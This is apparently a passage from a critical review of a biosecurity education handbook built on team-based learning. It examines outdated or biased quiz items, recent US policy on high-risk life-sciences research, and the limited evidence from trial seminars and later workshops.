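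In chapter 8, teams could take their answer to the first exercise from the quiz they have just completed and discussed. The exercise is to explain why life scientists have engaged so little with biosecurity. The last quiz question is about the main obstacle to dialogue between scientists and security experts, and the evident answer is that scientists' education has not exposed them to the subject. Option G in the exercise is almost the same. Option D, that most scientists know about biosecurity but do not share the security community's concerns, is a serious alternative, but a team that chooses it has to argue against the quiz answer it has just seen marked as correct.

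Other quiz questions also present judgements as facts. One in chapter 2 is about what the H5N1 controversy "has demonstrated", and the intended answer is evidently that scientists and the security community need to collaborate more closely. That is a reasonable opinion, but a scientist could conclude from the same events that security experts should have stayed out. Another question includes the statement that the young researchers were "not in the least surprised" by the attention, which seems meant to be false. The statement is partly true, because one of them in the Guide expected headlines but never imagined that the board would object to the paper.

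Many questions include a phrase such as "according to Chapter 8", so they fairly test whether learners have done the reading. The appeals session also lets learners object. Lecturers can avoid most of the trouble by telling learners that the quiz tests what the Guide says, and by not calling any option correct in the exercise that follows.

### What has gone out of date

The biggest change affects the H5N1 chapter. In July 2026 the White House approved a policy that bars federal funding for "dangerous" gain-of-function research. Clemson University's *New U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) lists increased transmissibility and altered host range among the outcomes that define this category. Both were at issue in 2011, so NIH would very probably have to refuse the two studies today. Researchers, institutions and funders must each attest that a project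 is outside the banned categories before funding or work can proceed, according to the *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) from ASPR, the US health department's preparedness office. A team working under American rules therefore has less discretion at stages 2 and 3 of the timeline than it had in 2016.

The Society of Environmental Journalists' news item *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026) reports that even some supporters of tighter regulation fear the ban's vague wording will confuse researchers about what the government will fund. According to NIH's *Release of U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), guidance was due within 120 days, and potentially dangerous projects would stay on hold until the agency had set its own requirements. A lecturer could still use the exercise,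 perhaps having teams work through the timeline twice, once under the 2011 rules and once under the 2026 rules.

The Guide's explanation of risky experiments has held up better. *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research* (Cobb, 2026) describes a shift in focus from a limited list of regulated pathogens to the possible consequences of the research. Van der Bruggen's chapter already includes a 2004 list of seven worrying kinds of experiment, defined by what they would achieve, and several match the new policy.

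Local biosafety committees appear in option C and in the anthrax scenario. NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026) sets out a draft policy that would strengthen these committees and extend the agency's guidelines from genetic engineering to all biohazards.

The expected answer to a quiz question in chapter 12 is that a voluntary protocol governs the screening of synthetic DNA orders. That answer may now be wrong for an American class. The US government introduced requirements for researchers with federal funding in 2024, and the White House ordered officials to revise or replace them in May 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety*.

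Some of the treaty material is also old. Chapter 6 has a question on the state of the BWC just before its 2016 Review Conference, and chapter 11 tests learners on a science review process that members agreed on in 2011. In chapter 7, learners sort a list of measures that includes a WHO strategy for 2012–2016 but not the framework WHO published in 2022.

None of the exercises is about artificial intelligence (AI). Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) reports that the 2026 US policy provides for a group of agencies to monitor the use of AI in biology. A class could discuss it in chapter 11, where teams choose any scientific development and advise BWC members on its risks and benefits.

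Lecturers can correct the old questions for their own classes, but the licence on Bradford's repository copy does not let them distribute an altered version. Lecturers at other universities therefore will not easily get those corrections.

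## What trial seminars found and how educators received the handbook

Before she wrote the Handbook, Novossiolova and her partners tested TBL with students and working scientists for three years. Those trials are the main evidence that the method suits biosecurity.

### The Bradford seminar of 2012

The first trial, in November 2012, lasted about three hours. Novossiolova describes it in her chapter of the Guide by Whitby and colleagues. The organisers divided the 30 participants into five teams. Four mixed people from different fields, and the fifth consisted of the tutors and two biosecurity experts. A week beforehand, everyone received summaries of two US National Research Council reports on biotechnology and security, and a short article on teaching research ethics. After the individual and team tests, the teams debated the bird flu controversy and designed posters to raise awareness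 of dual use.

The seminar was one of six that EUBARNet, a European network for raising awareness of biosecurity, held in 2012. Novossiolova compared the seminars on a single multiple-choice question, which asked for the best definition of the dual-use dilemma. She grouped the participants in two ways:

| Comparison | Group taught actively | Other group |
|---|---|---|
| Active learning and lectures | 45 people at Bradford and Delft | 165 people at Milan, Turin, Coimbra and Granada |
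| TBL and all other teaching | 30 people at Bradford | 210 people at the other five universities |

The group taught actively did better both times. In *Education and Security*, Mancini (2016), who had analysed the data for Novossiolova's chapter, describes the share of correct answers at Bradford and Delft as "considerably higher" than at the lectures. The figure of 210 is probably a mistake, because it is the sum of 45 and 165, which would be everyone at all six seminars. Without Bradford's 30, the other group has 180 people.

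The groups differed in country and probably language as well as teaching method, because participants attended seminars at different universities. The 30 people at Bradford included the tutors and experts, who presumably knew the answer already. Delft's seminar combined lectures with a workshop, so it was only partly active learning.

A bigger problem is that the same question opened Bradford's quiz. Mancini treats the answers as post-seminar survey data, but the Bradford questionnaire printed in the Guide has four open questions and does not ask for a definition. If the answers came from the quiz, they show what participants had learned from the reading or their teammates before the exercises began. If the organisers asked again at the end, participants had already answered the question twice and had a chance to discuss it. Either way, Bradford's participants had an advantage that had little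 to do with the exercises.

The lectures also seem to have conveyed the basic idea. On a differently worded question in the EUBARNet survey, 88% of respondents (150 people) chose the answer that dual use means peaceful and hostile applications. Given the size of the groups, most of them must have attended lectures. The Bradford question was harder because its wrong options included the older meaning of the term, civilian and military use. Part of the gap may therefore depend on which definition people had come across.

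The comparison is a reason to test TBL properly, but it can't show how much the method itself contributed or whether anyone remembered the definition a month later.

Participants' comments were favourable but not mainly about biosecurity. When the organisers asked what they had gained, 41% mentioned insights into TBL, 34% a better understanding of dual use and security, and 21% a better understanding of research ethics. These percentages are consistent with 29 completed questionnaires, in which case 41% would be 12 people. Another 34% said their understanding of teamwork had not changed. When asked what was important to remember about dual use, 41% named possible risks to society and 38% the need for scientists to be aware of it. Only 7%, or two people, mentioned the freedom to do research and publish it.

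Novossiolova concluded that the results "vividly" show that TBL is effective for teaching biosecurity to university students. One seminar and one quiz question are far too little evidence for that conclusion. By August 2013, Novossiolova and colleagues were already presenting the benefits of active learning at a side event for BWC diplomats in Geneva.

### Ten seminars in eight countries

In the Handbook, Novossiolova lists ten seminars that used TBL between 2012 and 2015:

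| Place | Date | Participants |
|---|---|---|
| Bradford, UK | November 2012 | 30, mostly students of several subjects |
| Tbilisi, Georgia | March 2014 | 36 life science practitioners and researchers |
| Zarqa, Jordan | March 2014 | 22 life science and medical students |
| Kyiv, Ukraine | April 2014 | 79 life science students |
| Chisinau, Moldova | May 2014 | 100 researchers, laboratory specialists and epidemiologists |
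| Rabat, Morocco | May 2014 | 39 PhD students |
| Odessa, Ukraine | May 2015 | 60 students on one day, 30 lecturers on the next |
| Sarob, Tajikistan | June 2015 | 60 researchers, doctors and officials |
| Tbilisi, Georgia | August 2015 | 30 life science professionals |
| Providence, United States | October 2015 | 28 practitioners, biosafety officers and officials |

By Novossiolova's figures, 514 people took part in the seminars. (The Guide gives 37 for Rabat, where she gives 39.) More than half, 284, attended seminars for professionals, although Bradford wrote the books mainly for undergraduates. She describes the feedback as "generally positive" but gives no scores.

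Some of the seminars used only parts of the format, but Novossiolova does not specify which seminars. Chisinau was probably one of them, because its 100 participants would have formed at least 15 teams of five to seven people, far too many for the two-hour timetable.

All ten seminars took place before either book came out, so they tested the method rather than the finished material. Mancini describes one that was much more like the 2012 seminar than a Handbook chapter. Students took the two tests, discussed the bird flu research, designed a poster and then worked on a scenario about the mousepox experiment.

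The list shows that the format is practical, since organisers used it with undergraduates, epidemiologists and government officials in countries with very different universities. But the organisers were Novossiolova and her partners, who knew the subject and the method well, so the ten seminars did not test whether a lecturer new to both could manage with the script.

### Satisfaction, knowledge and conduct

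The most useful evidence on courses of this kind is in Mancini's thesis, which covers projects in several countries. Mancini was an insider who wrote the thesis at Bradford, thanked Whitby for his support and had Dando as his internal examiner. Even so, he reports some unfavourable results from the projects he worked on. He evaluates the courses at four levels: whether learners liked them, what they learned, whether they behaved differently afterwards, and whether any risk fell as a result.

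Most learners responded favourably to the seminars. In the EUBARNet survey, 161 of 180 respondents found the topics very or quite interesting, and 164 would recommend such seminars to other students. In Project 18, a European Union project that ran four of the ten TBL seminars, 401 of 453 students surveyed agreed that the quality was high. Both projects included many traditional lectures, so this feedback does not show whether learners preferred TBL to ordinary teaching. However, some EUBARNet students asked for more interaction and more practical case studies, which is weak evidence in TBL's favour.

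What people learned is less clear. Project 18 asked its students to define laboratory biosafety before and after the seminars, and the share choosing the correct answer fell from 63% to 49%. On a question about laboratory biosecurity, it fell from 47% to 44%. Yet 56% of the same students reported learning about dual use, misuse and security.

Mancini suggests that many students had heard of biosafety but not of biosecurity, and that learning the new term made them unsure what biosafety meant. This is plausible, especially because the Handbook's own definition of biosecurity includes accidental misuse. Because he pooled results from lectures and active seminars in several languages, the fall in scores isn't evidence against TBL in particular. It does show that students can enjoy a seminar, believe they have learned something and still do worse on a basic definition.

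Students found it harder to apply ideas than to recall them in a written exam that followed a course on managing biological risks at a university Mancini does not name. All of them could list the five kinds of safety measure, but only half scored more than half marks for explaining the strengths and weaknesses of one. Only a quarter scored more than half marks when they had to work out from a picture which routes of exposure a mask protects against.

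The same gap may exist for dual use. After the EUBARNet seminars, only 48 of 180 respondents thought the research they studied could raise a dual-use issue. Mancini recognises that some of the others may have been right about their own field. But courses like these are meant to help scientists notice risks in their own work, and scientists can know the definition of dual use and still miss those risks.

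One professor he interviewed had this problem. Her students could explain dual use, but they could only retell the example from class, not apply the concept to other cases. She blamed herself because she had too few cases for both teaching and testing. This is a better argument for the Handbook than the satisfaction scores, because its 17 chapters of exercises provide the kind of material she lacked.

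Evidence on conduct comes mostly from interviews with professors who had taught such courses:

- One saw that PhD students who had taken a course handled solvents and protected themselves differently from those who had not.
- Another recalled a student who came into the laboratory and began to question how people did things there.
- A third heard colleagues complain that students were now asking awkward questions about waste disposal.
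- A fourth found students much more willing to discuss the risks of a project, but thought it would take about two more years to tell whether their behaviour had changed.

These accounts are encouraging, but the professors were judging their own teaching, and several of the examples are about ordinary laboratory safety rather than deliberate misuse. One professor pointed out that a student who knows the rules may not be able to follow them if a senior colleague says there is no need. Mancini himself calls the results on behaviour and risk "still scarce". The thesis does not measure whether anyone became less likely to misuse biology.

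### Evidence from other subjects

Novossiolova's chapter also relies on *How People Learn*, a US National Academy of Sciences report, which found that active learning makes students more likely to use what they know in new situations without prompting. This matters for biosecurity because nobody will prompt a researcher to notice an unexpected risk. But the finding is about active learning in general, not a two-hour TBL session.

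Lida Anestidou and Jay Labov are more cautious about active learning in the chapter before Novossiolova's in the Guide by Whitby and colleagues. They drew on teaching institutes that the National Academy of Sciences ran for university staff from the Middle East, North Africa and Asia. They accept that active learning helps to interest students in science, and report that American lecturers who receive enough training prefer it, though they may find it hard to keep up. They wrote that research was still needed on whether it works as well in other educational settings, and that the evidence from their own institutes was growing "but still limited". Eight of Novossiolova's ten seminars took place outside Britain and the United States, so this caution applies to most of her trials.

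### The Stockholm workshop

A later trial used the same method with new material. In *Team-Based Learning and Threshold Concepts in Biological Security and Dual-Use*, Whitby, Dando and colleagues (2024) report on a workshop for neuroscientists at the Karolinska Institute in Stockholm in November 2018. The workshop covered CRISPR, a cheap and fairly simple technique for editing genes. About 15 people took part, from postgraduate students to professional scientists.

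The exercises resembled those in the Handbook. In one, the teams played plant geneticists who had found a way to edit crops directly in the field, using aphids to spread an engineered virus. The method was meant to make plants hardier, but someone could also use it to attack a country's harvest. Each team had to agree on the most important actions the scientists could take.

Participants got 80% of the answers right on the seven quiz questions when working alone and 90% right in their teams. In the 2024 paper, Whitby and colleagues present the rise as evidence of better knowledge but also write that they expected it. Nobody tested the participants alone again, so the rise is weak evidence of what each of them learned.

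The new element was a search for "threshold concepts", a term from the education researchers Jan Meyer and Ray Land for ideas that change how learners see a subject once they grasp them and that are hard to unlearn. The organisers gave participants eight headings based on this theory, such as "transformative" and "irreversible", and asked them to write their thoughts under each. Of the 14 people who responded, 13 wrote something under "irreversible" and 11 under "transformative".

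One participant expected it to be harder in future to do research without thinking through ethical questions. Another wrote that the process "involves messy journeys back and forth", which is almost exactly how Meyer and Land describe it. But the headings prompted participants to report a change, so their answers do not prove that one took place.

The organisers did not follow participants up, and they ask in the paper "how long would any such change last" once people return to busy laboratories. In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced that he had edited the genes of human embryos. The organisers are less careful when they suggest that someone might have raised questions earlier if he and his colleagues had taken a course like theirs. This is possible, but a workshop for 15 neuroscientists provides no evidence for it.

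The paper also casts doubt on the 2012 comparison. It defines dual use as "research results that have both civilian and military applications", which is almost identical to an option that the Bradford quiz evidently counted as wrong. Some people at the 2012 lectures may therefore have lost the point for choosing a definition that two of the Guide's editors later used.

### Reception among educators

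The favourable opinions come from people close to the project. In the Handbook's acknowledgements, Novossiolova thanks all four people who wrote the Stockholm paper, including Tweddell and McCarter. The paper supports the method but does not cite the Handbook. Mancini, whom she also thanks, recommends the Guide, the Handbook, Bradford's earlier online module and a curriculum from Sandia National Laboratories in the United States as material that lecturers can adapt. In his view, the Handbook confirms that TBL can work for different areas of biological risk. He finished his thesis in the year the Handbook came out, and his classroom results come from earlier courses.

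The comic strip *Education and Awareness-Raising 2*, in London Metropolitan University's repository, gives similar advice through a conversation between lecturers. One wants to get students more involved, and they discuss case studies and role plays. They decide to have students apply the World Organisation for Animal Health's guidelines for responsible veterinary research to a dual-use case, weighing its risks and benefits and looking for ways to reduce the risks. One character complains that developing lectures on the subject took "forever", but finds some comfort in the teaching resources available online. The strip is probably part of the series that Novossiolova co-wrote, so it shows how she and her colleagues spread their ideas rather than how other people received them.

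At a workshop in a country that Mancini does not name, professors outside this circle questioned whether ready-made teaching materials would suit their students. The project team helped them write their own activities, each with a single learning objective and lasting 30 minutes to an hour. A standard lesson there lasts 50 minutes, less than half the time Novossiolova allows for one topic. Mancini also accepts that lectures are sometimes the only realistic choice, for example when classes are very large.
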